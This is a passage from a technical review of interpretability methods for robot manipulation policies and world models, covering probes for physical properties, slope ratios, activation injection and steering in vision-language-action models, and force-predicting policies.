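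The same team tested whether the memory affected the hand's behaviour. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy gradually got faster at flipping the cube, settling at about 4 seconds a flip, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. When the researchers wiped the memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The policy therefore relied on something in its memory. But wiping removes everything in the memory, so the slower flip doesn't show that the policy had been using the cube's size.

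*RMA* (2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, builds such an estimate into the controller of a legged robot. In simulation, mass, friction and the other settings of each run are known, and a short code called the extrinsics vector summarises them. A separate network learns to estimate this code from the robot's recent states and actions, which are also available outside the simulator. It updates the estimate 10 times a second, and the walking policy, which runs 100 times a second, takes the latest estimate as an input.

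An experimenter can therefore change the code and watch the gait. But no single number in it has to stand for mass, so someone who wants to know what it says about mass still needs a probe. (A policy that outputs an explicit estimate in kilograms makes a claim that anyone can check with scales.)

### Finding the balance point of a bar

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, present SCOUT, a system that corrects such a code after each failed attempt. In one task, a robot has to lift an uneven bar without knowing where its centre of mass lies. Two networks share a list of numbers q, which the researchers call a belief. One network predicts the outcome of an action and the other proposes the next action. After an attempt, SCOUT compares the predicted and observed outcomes and adjusts q in small steps:

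q_new = q − α∇L(q)

L is the squared prediction error over the attempts so far, and α sets the step size. The weights of both networks stay fixed. If the bar tips to the left, q moves towards values that would have predicted that tip, and the next grasp changes because it also depends on q.

To find out whether q encodes the centre of mass, the researchers simulated 800 runs of lifting a bar and 800 of pushing one. They excluded failed runs and runs that succeeded before q had changed, which left 621 lifting runs and 630 pushing runs. A nonlinear probe estimated the centre of mass from q with an R² of 0.982 for lifting and 0.965 for pushing on held-out runs. The networks' training had not specified which part of q should represent the centre of mass.

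Those very high scores were probably helped by the researchers' choice to take q at the successful attempt. The action in these tasks is the point where the hand grips or pushes the bar, and a good point lies near the centre of mass. In the runs they kept, the robot's chosen point was therefore close to the centre of mass. Since q helps determine the chosen point, a probe could score well by reading that point instead of the centre of mass. Reading q before unsuccessful attempts, when the two points differ, would show which one the probe reads.

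A test with doors gives better evidence that SCOUT uses what it stores. A closed door may open by pushing or pulling, on the left or on the right. Li and colleagues let the system adapt q through three failures on one door, then used that q on a differently shaped door that opens the same way. With the transferred q, 91 per cent of the 100 actions with the most weight had the right direction, compared with 26 per cent for the starting q and 89 per cent for a q adapted on the second door itself. Since only q changed, it caused the difference. Transplanting an internal state is close to activation injection, which replaces activations during a run. However, the test covers four ways of opening a door, not a continuous property such as mass.

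In another task, the robot had to slide a brick, and friction was the hidden property. SCOUT needed 3.37 attempts on average, compared with 6.39 for a similar policy that did not adapt. SCOUT's belief probably contained some information about friction, but the researchers probed it only for the centre of mass.

### Objects that differ only in their physics

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a more complete set of controls in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, for which they built a simulated environment called PokeWorld. They studied networks that are world models, not policies, because they don't choose actions.

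In PokeWorld, a finger pushes a round object around a flat arena. The object's mass m, drag coefficient γ and contact stiffness k change from one episode to the next, while its appearance stays the same. Its velocity v follows

m dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w, with f_c = k d^(3/2) n

Here f_w is the force from a wall, f_c is the contact force, d is how far the finger presses into the object, and n is the contact direction. Doubling k doubles the force at the same depth. The simulator also adds light damping at the contact.

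Unlike the friction under the box, drag grows with speed and vanishes at rest, so any push, however light, starts the object moving. PokeWorld has no equivalent of the threshold μmg, so its results for drag may not carry over to a box that sticks.

Drag, mass and stiffness each affect a push differently. Drag slows the object after the finger lets go, and the speed falls as e^(−γt) regardless of mass. Over 0.8 seconds, an object with the lowest drag in the study keeps 67 per cent of its speed and one with the highest keeps 4 per cent. Mass determines how much speed a given push adds. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the peak in contact force, but it hardly affects the object's path.

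The sensor streams are a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, and touch. The touch stream includes the highest force in each time step, because averaging over the step would erase the peak that reveals stiffness.

To estimate what information these streams contain, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network for each property on 16-step windows of sensor data. In windows with contact, the networks recovered mass with an R² of 0.71, drag with 0.41 and stiffness with 0.78. (Here and later, scores for mass and stiffness refer to their logarithms.) Drag was hard to recover because windows with contact rarely include a free glide. On glides alone, the drag network reached 0.99 from the images.

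### Touch as an input and touch as a target

The world models differed in which streams they received and which they had to predict, but had the same architecture, training data and amount of computation. In each model, an encoder turns each time step into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and a second network summarises the history of embeddings and actions. All the models learned to predict embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also had to predict the finger's future position and velocity (its proprioception), future touch readings, or both.

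The researchers then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to its summary of the last 16 steps. They fitted the probes on 1,600 new episodes and tested them on another 800.

| The model receives | It predicts, besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| images | nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| images, proprioception, touch | nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| images | proprioception | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
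| images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| images | proprioception, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| images, proprioception, touch | proprioception, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *separate estimator on the raw data* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, the probe found no stiffness information in the second row's model, even though this model received the full touch stream, from which the separate estimator recovered stiffness well. The fourth model never received touch but had to predict it, and its stiffness readout was 0.43.

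The training objective explains the difference. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average outcome given what it has observed, so a property helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the object's path, and therefore the future images, but it changes the next force peak. Tan and colleagues tested this by varying the weight given to moments of contact in the touch objective. As they lowered the weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0. They trained only one model at each setting, but such a gradual decline is hard to attribute to chance.

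A world model without touch input can reveal stiffness, probably because the images show how far the finger overlaps the object. At a given force, the finger sinks deeper into a soft object. The separate estimator, which scored −0.03, lacked this cue because it had only the actions and the object's path from the images. As the researchers note, that score is only what one particular estimator achieved, and the world model's better result shows that it is not an upper limit.

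A linear probe may also miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. The researchers therefore repeated the measurements with small neural networks as probes, and again found stiffness only when the model had to predict touch. However, the nonlinear probe also scored zero for mass in the second model, where the linear probe had reached 0.21. A nonlinear probe can represent any linear rule, so it should have done at least as well. Its zeros may therefore reflect poor fitting rather than missing information, which weakens the check.

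These results suggest that adding a wrench input to a policy doesn't guarantee that properties revealed by the wrench will be readable from its network, if the training objective can be met without them. A policy trained to copy demonstrated motions is more likely to retain information about stiffness if the demonstrators moved differently on soft and hard objects than if they moved the same way on both.

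### When readout and use come apart

A probe shows that a quantity is readable, but the network's own output may not depend on it. Tan and colleagues measured that dependence with a slope ratio. They regressed the model's forecast ŷ on a physical parameter θ, did the same for the true outcome y from the simulator, and divided one slope by the other:

S = β(ŷ, θ) / β(y, θ)

Each β is the change in the outcome per unit of the parameter, with the starting state and the other parameters held constant in the regression. If one more unit of drag shortens the true glide by 10 cm and the forecast glide by 4 cm, the slope ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the parameter as strongly as the true outcome does, 0 means the forecast doesn't depend on it, and a negative value means the forecast changes in the wrong direction.

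For the model that received and predicted every stream, the drag readout was only 0.12 in the contact windows, but the slope ratio for drag in its forecasts of free glides was 1.04. These figures come from different situations, and the probe did better on glides, though still much worse than the separate estimator. Even so, relying on the probe would have meant underestimating how well the model accounted for drag. The forecasts were also too short on average, which the slope ratio does not show because a constant error leaves the slope unchanged.

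The opposite case came from a model that the researchers trained with extra targets in which each parameter appears directly, to make the parameters easier to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. On the same glides, the probe read drag almost perfectly from this model, but the model's forecast distances grew with drag when they should have shrunk.

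Three further models, which all received the object's position and velocity, allow a closer comparison. One had ordinary training, one had the extra targets, and one received the true parameters.

| | Ordinary training | Extra targets | True parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio, effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
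| Stiffness: slope ratio, push against retreat | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio, glide after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Adding the extra targets made mass and drag far easier to read from the models' internal state, but it affected the forecasts much less. The error in the predicted effect of a push did not fall. Results were better for stiffness, which the researchers attributed to the models having to predict peak force even without the extra targets.

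Sometimes the design of a network makes a readable property unusable. In the earlier models, the longer forecasts were sums of two parts, one computed from the history h and one from the planned actions A:

forecast = W_h h + W_a φ(A) + b

To predict what a push would add, one subtracts the forecast for no push from the forecast for a push. The history part is the same in both and cancels:

predicted effect = W_a (φ(A₁) − φ(A₀))

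The predicted effect of changing the action can't depend on anything h contains about mass or stiffness, and the measured slope ratios for this effect were about zero for both properties. When the same model forecast peak force under the recorded actions, its slope ratio for stiffness was about 0.53. The model used stiffness to predict what would happen next but could not use it to compare two actions, which a robot needs to do to decide how hard to push.

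Finally, Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new output layers on it. Layers trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, where predicting no effect would give an error of 1. Layers trained directly on the effect had an error of 0.19, and the slope ratio for mass rose from 0.18 to 0.60. They conclude that the output layers' training objective limited the predictions more than the content of the representation did.

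Their results for the ordinary model complicate that conclusion. Training on the effect also brought that model's error down to 0.19, but the slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, so most of the gain in accuracy evidently came from something other than mass. A network can therefore predict the effect of a push fairly well on average even when its predictions barely depend on the object's mass. Only the slope ratio shows this problem.

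### A high score from an untrained network

The researchers repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of real-robot recordings that includes camera footage, hand positions and wrist force measurements. The recordings don't include the objects' mass or stiffness, so the researchers had the probe read force instead. They tested it on 12 tasks that were not used in training.

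| Model | Force now | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| receives images, hand pose and force; predicts only embeddings | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| receives the same; also predicts pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| receives the same; untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| separate estimator on the raw history | – | 0.46 |

The probe scored 0.91 on an untrained network with random weights, so the 0.88 does not by itself show that the trained model had learned about force. The force reading was an input to the network, and the probe could still recover it from the embedding. Training the network to predict only embeddings made the reading unrecoverable, but adding force as a prediction target kept it recoverable.

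Predicting future force is a harder test because the current reading doesn't determine it. The trained model scored 0.47, while the untrained network and a small network given only the current force and pose both scored 0.38. Training therefore added some information about how forces develop, but the gain is modest, and the separate estimator did as well from the raw history.

Many policies receive force as an input, so a probe for contact or present force should always be compared with the same probe on an untrained network. This control matters less for a probe that predicts mass before the robot has touched anything, because no force reading contains information about the mass yet.

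### Applying the slope ratio to a policy

An experimenter can compare a world model's forecast with the true outcome, but a policy outputs an action, and mechanics seldom determines a single correct action. To calculate a slope ratio for a policy, the experimenter has to replace the forecast with the commanded action and the true outcome with the action the task requires.

The impedance controller supplies that reference for starting the box moving. The hand's target must lie beyond the face of the box by at least μmg divided by the controller's stiffness. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a stiffness of 300 N per metre, this is 9.8 mm per kilogram. If the policy sets its target 4 mm deeper for each extra kilogram, its slope ratio for mass is about 0.4.

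A low slope ratio would not always be a fault. A policy that always sets the target 5 cm deep pushes with up to 15 N and moves any box up to about 5 kg, even though its slope ratio is 0. The test is informative only if a fixed push can fail the task, for example because the box must move without the force exceeding the threshold by more than 1 N. Using the demonstrators' pushes as the reference would avoid the calculation, but the ratio would then measure imitation rather than agreement with mechanics.

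The policy must also be able to infer the mass. Boxes of different mass must look the same, and the recorded history must include a push that reveals the difference. The policy of Parés-Morlans and colleagues receives only about 0.07 seconds of force history. Unless it has another form of memory, it no longer has the information from one push when the next begins. Finally, the experimenter has to compare commands before the box's motion changes the observations, and average over the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements.

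None of the studies above has done this for a manipulation policy and a physical parameter. There is evidence, however, that information readable from a policy's internal state can fail to control its actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that had to pick up a named object and place it in a basket. The researchers kept the scene the same and changed only the name, for instance from ketchup to milk, with both objects within reach.

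Four policies in simulation went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. On real robots, π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2 per cent of trials and with the requested one in 5.8 per cent. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 90.8 and 3.3 per cent. Yet a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly from both models' activations. The policies had learned to associate each scene with one task, and they usually followed that association instead of the instruction.

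That probe read activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the word "milk" enters the network, so an untrained network might also have scored highly. We can therefore infer little from the high score about how far the information travelled towards the part of the network that generates actions. Jiang and colleagues also state that decodability doesn't establish causal use. Their strongest evidence is behavioural. When they changed the instruction, the network's activations reflected the change, but the robot usually reached for the same object as before.

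The experiment concerns names rather than physical properties, but a box-pushing policy could fail in the same way if its training recordings paired each table with one box. The policy might detect from the wrench that a new box is heavy and still push it the way it pushed the usual box at that table.

### What success and failure establish

If a probe predicts mass on new boxes, and clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network, training has left information in the activations that correlates with mass. That information may not be mass itself. With the red and blue boxes, for instance, a probe can infer mass from colour. Swapping the loads between the boxes tests for this, because estimates based on colour will then be wrong. If the estimates follow the loads instead, the network has encoded something physical. To find out whether this affects the push, the experimenter has to vary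 the load and measure the commanded push, or change the activations themselves.

When a probe fails, the first thing to check is whether the sensor data contain enough information to recover the property. If a separate estimator can't recover it from the same data, the probe's failure is weak evidence about the network. If the estimator can, the network may have discarded the property, stored it in a form the probe can't read, or kept only the part its task needs. The glide forecasts in PokeWorld show that a network's predictions can depend correctly on drag even when a probe reads drag poorly.

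The force needed to start a box moving depends on the product of its mass and friction coefficient, so a policy that only has to start boxes could store only that product. If mass and friction vary independently and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, a linear probe for the logarithm of either one would then reach an R² of at most 0.5, even though the network held all the information the push requires. A probe for the product would score 1. Before concluding that a policy has learned only part of the mechanics, an experimenter should therefore write down the equation for the task and probe for the combination that appears in it.

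## Editing a policy's activations and watching the robot

A probe can find a quantity in a network's activations that the network never uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the activations during a run. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the robot's behaviour comes from the change. It is harder to infer from that difference how the unedited policy works.

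### How the edits work

Most VLAs are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each piece of its input, such as an image patch, a word or a planned movement, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. An edit changes this total at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. Many VLAs have two stacks of layers: a vision-language model that processes the images and instruction, and a smaller "action expert" that generates the movements.

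Activation injection copies numbers from one run into another. The experimenter records the residual stream h at a layer during a successful run of task A, then overwrites the same layer at every time step t of task B:

h_t (task B) ← h_t (task A)

Steering makes a smaller change. It adds a direction d, which the experimenter associates with a concept such as "slow", at a chosen strength α:

h ← h + αd

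A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions without anyone choosing a concept first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

ĥ = b + Σ z_i d_i

Here z_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is the direction that the feature adds, and b is a constant. The hope is that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. To edit a feature, the experimenter multiplies its activity by α and adds only the resulting difference to the original activations:

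h ← h + (α − 1) z_i d_i

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. If the feature's activity z_i is 2 and α is 1.5, the edit adds one copy of d_i. This kind of edit can't switch on an inactive feature, because its z_i is zero.

An edit can change the robot's next command, the path of its hand or how often it completes the task. A change in success rate is the least specific of these effects, because almost any large disturbance can make a robot fail. The edit therefore needs to be compared with one of the same size in a random direction.

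### Steering speed and lift height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for directions in the activations whose meaning can be put into words. Part of each transformer layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The network's vocabulary includes both ordinary words and codes for robot actions, so the researchers could list the words that each vector makes most likely. They grouped vectors whose lists contained words like "slow" or "fast" and set all the weights in a group to a fixed value during a run.

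In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the hand moved an average of 27.7 per cent further per step with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. The difference varied widely with the number of vectors and the strength of the edit.

For a physical test, the researchers trained π0-FAST, another VLA, on 75 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a toy penguin in a basket. The demonstrators lifted the toy to a low, medium or high height, but the instruction was always the same. Over ten runs per condition, raising the weights of six "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts. Doing the same with six random vectors made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than raising the "low" vectors' weights. Raising the weights of the "high" vectors barely changed the lift height.

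The test of speed was less direct. At each step, the researchers calculated what the policy would command under every edit, but the arm carried out only the unedited command. The "slow" vectors shortened the predicted movements, but the experiment doesn't show that a steered arm would have finished the task slowly, or at all.

The two experiments measured speed and height but not force, and the same edit could have a different effect during contact. If steering towards "slow" led a policy to set its target 1 cm beyond the face of a rigid 2 kg box instead of 2 cm, the controller's push would fall from 6 N to 3 N, too little to move the box. Testing the edit only in free air would not reveal this.

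### Features that change at events

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, started from the robot's behaviour instead of words. They reduced each run to the fewest moments whose hand positions, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the hand's actual path. They then grouped similar moments from different runs of a task, using the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper's state and the time elapsed, and counted each recurring group as an event. A feature scores highly if its activity spikes, rises or falls at these events.

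Before editing any feature, the researchers checked whether their autoencoders preserved the information needed for control. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations, but replacing the activations with it cut the success rate from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 possible values, so a small error can select the wrong one, and the errors add up during the run. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs with reconstructed activations. Because a nearly perfect reconstruction can still lose information needed for control, the researchers added only the difference made by each edit to the original activations, which kept whatever the autoencoder had missed.

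Removing single features had very different effects in different networks:

| Where the feature was | Success without an edit | Change after removing an event feature | Change after removing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | −19.2 points | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

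In OpenVLA, removing features chosen for changing at events hurt performance more than removing features chosen for being highly active, which lowered it by only 4 to 5 points. In the action expert of π0.5, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks, whichever way the researchers had ranked it. In both networks, removing features selected on one task did nearly as much damage on another. These features probably belong to computations that many movements share, so removing them reveals little about any particular event.

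Amplifying a feature gave more specific results. Jin and colleagues tested three ranked features and three random ones on each of two bowl-placing tasks. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher in the first task, and amplifying a different feature made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in the second. The robot completed all 50 of these runs. However, one of the two features came from the random sample, so its usefulness for steering did not come from the link to events.

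They also applied Häon and colleagues' word-based method to a physical arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips on a table. Vectors associated with each colour did not reliably steer the arm to chips of that colour, and their effects overlapped with those of random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Evidently, the method's success in steering the arm's height doesn't carry over to steering which object it chooses.

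### Whether the events are contacts

Some of the events probably coincide with contacts, because grasping or releasing an object usually changes the hand's path, but the study does not establish which ones. For OpenVLA's runs, the researchers had a vision-language model label each event from short strips of camera images, and one of the six labels is "contact". They did not check these labels against force-sensor readings or the simulator's record of contact, and they did not use them to choose features.

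Motion also doesn't reliably indicate force. When the push on a stuck box rises from 1 N to 5 N, the hand barely moves, so this method finds no event. Yet it can find one when the hand turns without touching anything. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss an object slipping in the gripper if the hand's path stayed the same, and they leave events based on contact and force to future work.

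### Transplanting one task into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced a policy's entire activations to test whether they represent a task, such as picking up a cup, or a movement to a fixed place. In their main experiment, they gave π0.5 the images and instruction for task B, but overwrote the activations in the last two of its action expert's 18 layers with those recorded during task A. They did this for all 50 movements that the network plans at a time.

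To score a run, they compared the direction of each command with the corresponding commands from unedited runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

Here a is the command after injection, and a_A and a_B are the recorded commands for tasks A and B. The cosine is 1 for commands in the same direction and 0 for commands at right angles. If the command after injection has a cosine of 0.9 with a_A and 0.2 with a_B, Δ is 0.7 and the command counts as an override. The main override rate leaves out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

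| Model | Runs | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

*These two rates compare the hand's velocity instead of the commands, and cover somewhat fewer runs.

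A sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions. Injection at the chosen point did not change its actions at all, so its rate of zero doesn't show how it represents a task.

The counting method hardly changes the rate for π0.5. For X-VLA, 60 per cent of the steps were near-ties, so the 99.8 per cent rate covers only the remaining steps. If the near-ties are included and the comparison still uses commands, its rate is 39.5 per cent. Near-ties made up only 5.6 per cent of GR00T's steps, so they do not explain the fall in its rate from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent. Its commands often pointed the way they had in task A, but its hand seldom moved that way. The claim is about where the robot goes, so the lower figure deserves at least as much weight as the higher one.

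A cosine also ignores size. Targets 1 mm and 10 mm beyond the face of a motionless box lie in the same direction, but they produce pushes of 0.3 N and 3 N. The override rate could therefore be perfect even if the force were off by a factor of ten.

### A random direction of the same size

Grant and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance could push the network back into a familiar movement by replacing the injected activations with random numbers of the same overall size, at the same two layers of π0.5. Of 50 runs, 22 per cent resembled task A, 42 per cent resembled task B and the rest did not clearly resemble either. In a larger repeat with 200 runs, the override rate was 45.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The content of the recorded activations, rather than disturbance alone, therefore produced the override.

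The strength of the edit mattered too. The researchers mixed live and recorded activations in different proportions, with 35 runs for each mixture. When a quarter of the mixture came from task A, 4 runs resembled task A. When half of it did, 34 runs resembled task A, although success at task B had already fallen from 34 runs to 3.

Another control weakens the idea that the injected activations make the robot carry out a whole task in sequence. In one set of runs, shuffling the recorded time steps lowered the override rate only from 100 to 87.0 per cent. A run can evidently count as an override even if the robot makes the movements of task A in an order that would never complete it.

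### Moving the object

We can't tell from a high override rate whether the robot is heading for an object or for a place. Grant and colleagues did 1,614 of the 1,968 runs with π0.5 on a group of tasks that share one scene, so the object needed for task A was usually present, near where it had been during the recording. A robot that located the object would therefore move to the same spot as one that repeated a stored movement.

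Moving the object distinguishes the two explanations. If the object is 10 cm to the left of its recorded position, a robot that goes to the object should move 10 cm further left, while a robot that goes to the recorded position should close its gripper on air.

The researchers ran this test on a UR10e arm, with a version of π0.5 they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. The two tasks in the experiment were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The researchers first injected each task into the other with the objects in their usual places.

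| Edit | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| none | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| random direction, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with the toy, the arm reached for it but could not grasp it. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm and injected the same activations again. In all 50 trials, 25 for each task, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

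### Why 50 out of 50 was to be expected

The result is less surprising given that only a short conversion from numbers to movements follows the action expert's last layer. When recorded activations replace everything in that layer, the live camera images can no longer affect the command.

The policy's random starting numbers are the only other thing that could alter the result. When Grant and colleagues also reused the starting numbers from task A in simulation, the policy reproduced the recorded action exactly. They reused them on the physical arm too, because fresh random numbers had made its movements unreliable. The edited policy should therefore have issued the recorded commands regardless of camera input. Playing back those commands without the network should also have sent the arm to the old position.

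In a policy that tracks objects perfectly, the early layers would locate the toy and the last layer would hold the movement towards that location. Injecting last-layer activations recorded before the toy moved would therefore send the arm to the toy's old position, as it would with a policy that had memorised a path. The test shows whether the injected activations direct the arm to the object or to a place, but not whether the policy that produced them tracks objects or has memorised a path.

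Without injection, the arm did reach for the moved object. This result is better evidence of how the policy ordinarily works, and it counts against the view that the policy could only repeat a stored path. Grant and colleagues conclude that the locking to coordinates comes from the injected activations. Their broader claim that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements bound to coordinates needs other evidence.

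Some of that support comes from simulation, where the success rate of π0.5 fell from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent on a benchmark that moves the objects. A policy that always reached for the same places would fail this way, but so would one that located the object slightly wrongly and missed its grasp. The physical evidence also covers only one model and one pair of tasks.

Injecting at an earlier layer would be more revealing, because the later layers could still combine the injected goal with live images. Grant and colleagues did part of this by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler and adding a single direction, calculated from runs with the true instruction, at an early layer of π0.5's vision-language part. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. But the direction came from runs in the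 same scene, so the edit may not have conveyed a goal that the rest of the network could apply to a new layout. Moving the object and checking whether the robot still found it would test this.

### Restoring an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used injection to trace the influence of language inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and recorded how the predicted action changed. Then they restored the activations from the original instruction, one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the prediction closer to the demonstrated action, that layer carries information about the instruction that affects the output.

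Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions. More abstract wording and the names of absent objects had less effect. The sensitive layers differed between the two models. The tests used recorded moments from a simulation benchmark, so no robot acted on the predictions. The researchers point out that the tests can show where language influences a model, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

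They also tried a method that takes less compute, using gradients to estimate the effect of restoring a layer. The estimates closely matched the effects of actual replacements for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Contact would be difficult for this method, because the gradient can be zero while a box sticks.

### An edit to a policy that reads force

None of these four studies edited a policy that takes force or touch as an input. The box task suggests a way to do this that avoids the ambiguity of the UR10e experiment.

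The experiment needs two boxes that look the same but weigh 1 kg and 3 kg. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, they start to move at 2.9 N and 8.8 N. The policy needs enough memory to adjust its second push based on the first, and its training has to penalise excess force, because otherwise it could use the same hard push for both boxes. After the first push, the experimenter moves the box 10 cm to one side and lets the policy push again.

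Just before the second contact, the experimenter replaces some activations from a run with the light box by those from a run with the heavy box. The edit should cover only the parts of an early or middle layer that hold the history of force and motion. The current images then still reach the later layers, and the box's new position separates three possibilities:

| What the injected activations supply | Where the hand pushes | How deep it sets the target |
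|---|---|---|
| a recorded movement | at the box's position in the recording | as in the recording |
| the force needed to start the box | at the box's present position | about 2 cm deeper than without the edit |
| nothing that affects the push | at the box's present position | unchanged |

The 2 cm is the extra force needed to start the heavy box moving, 5.9 N, divided by the stiffness of the controller's spring, 300 N per metre. If a policy tracked the required force only partly, the target would move less. The recorded run has to start with the box in a different place from the edited run, or the predicted position would again be the same in the first two rows.

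Activations from another run with a light box should leave the depth unchanged. If they don't, the transplant itself is disturbing the policy. A random edit of the same size is another control, and the runs being compared should use the same random starting numbers. The experimenter also needs to cap the depth of the target. A cap of 5 cm, for instance, limits a push on a motionless box to 15 N. Similarly, Jin and colleagues limited the strength of their edits on a real arm because a slightly stronger edit could turn normal movement into large, unstable swings.

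Swapping activations between a 2 kg box and a 3 kg box on a smoother table would show which property the network uses, because both boxes start to move at 5.9 N. If the activations supply only this starting force, the swap should not change the depth of the target. If the depth does change, the policy depends on something else that differs between the two runs, such as mass, friction or how the box moved after the first push.

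The first command after the edit shows the edit's effect most clearly, because the wrench has not yet responded. Letting the run continue would show whether live force readings correct the mistake. The light box will start to move long before the push reaches 8.8 N, and a policy that uses its force sensor should stop deepening the target at that point. To check that the sensor is responsible, the experimenter could repeat the run with the live wrench replaced by readings from a motionless box. If the policy still stops deepening the target, it is relying on the cameras or the joint readings.

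## Policies that predict forces, contacts or object properties on the way to an action

An experimenter who edits a network's activations first has to work out what they stand for. Some designers avoid this problem by making the policy output a physical quantity, such as a friction coefficient or a force in newtons, before it chooses an action. Anyone can then compare the number with the reading of a scale, a spring balance or a force sensor. (A contact gate is a crude version of the same idea, with a number between 0 and 1 in place of a force.)

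Such a number explains the action only if the action depends on it. Suppose the box-pushing policy estimates a friction coefficient of 0.3. In one design, a second network calculates the push from this estimate, so the push depends on it. In another design, the same internal features feed two separate outputs, one for friction and one for the action. Training the friction output may improve the shared features, but deleting it from the finished policy would not change any push. A side prediction like this is in effect a probe trained together with the policy.

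### Poking a puck before striking it

In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) built a system of the first kind. A robot has to strike a puck so that it stops in a target area beyond the robot's reach. The robot gets only one strike, so it needs to find out beforehand how the puck slides. One policy pokes the puck, an estimator works out the puck's properties from its motion, and another policy uses the estimates to strike.

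The estimator receives the positions of the puck and the pusher and the puck's orientation 24 times a second, but no force readings. It outputs static friction, dynamic friction, mass, restitution (how strongly the puck bounces off the pusher) and centre of mass. The training data come from simulated pucks, so the true values are available as targets.

The estimator consists of five networks that started from different random weights. Each one gives an estimate and a variance, and the system combines them:

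total variance = average of the five variances + variance of the five estimates

The first term reflects noise in the data, and the second reflects disagreement among the networks that more training data might remove. If the networks estimate friction at 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.12 with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The robot keeps poking until the uncertainty of every property falls below a threshold. The striking policy then receives the final estimates instead of the true values it received during training.

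To decide how accurate each estimate had to be, Aoyama and colleagues gave the striking policy a wrong value for one property at a time, in simulation, and recorded how often it still hit the target. Errors in dynamic friction and in the sideways position of the centre of mass did the most damage, while errors in static friction mattered less. This agrees with mechanics. A puck that leaves the pusher at speed v slides a distance

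d = v² / 2μg

where μ is the dynamic friction coefficient. The target is a square with sides of 20 cm. If its centre is 1 m away and the friction estimate is 10 per cent too high, a correctly calculated strike sends the puck 10 cm too far, to the edge of the square.

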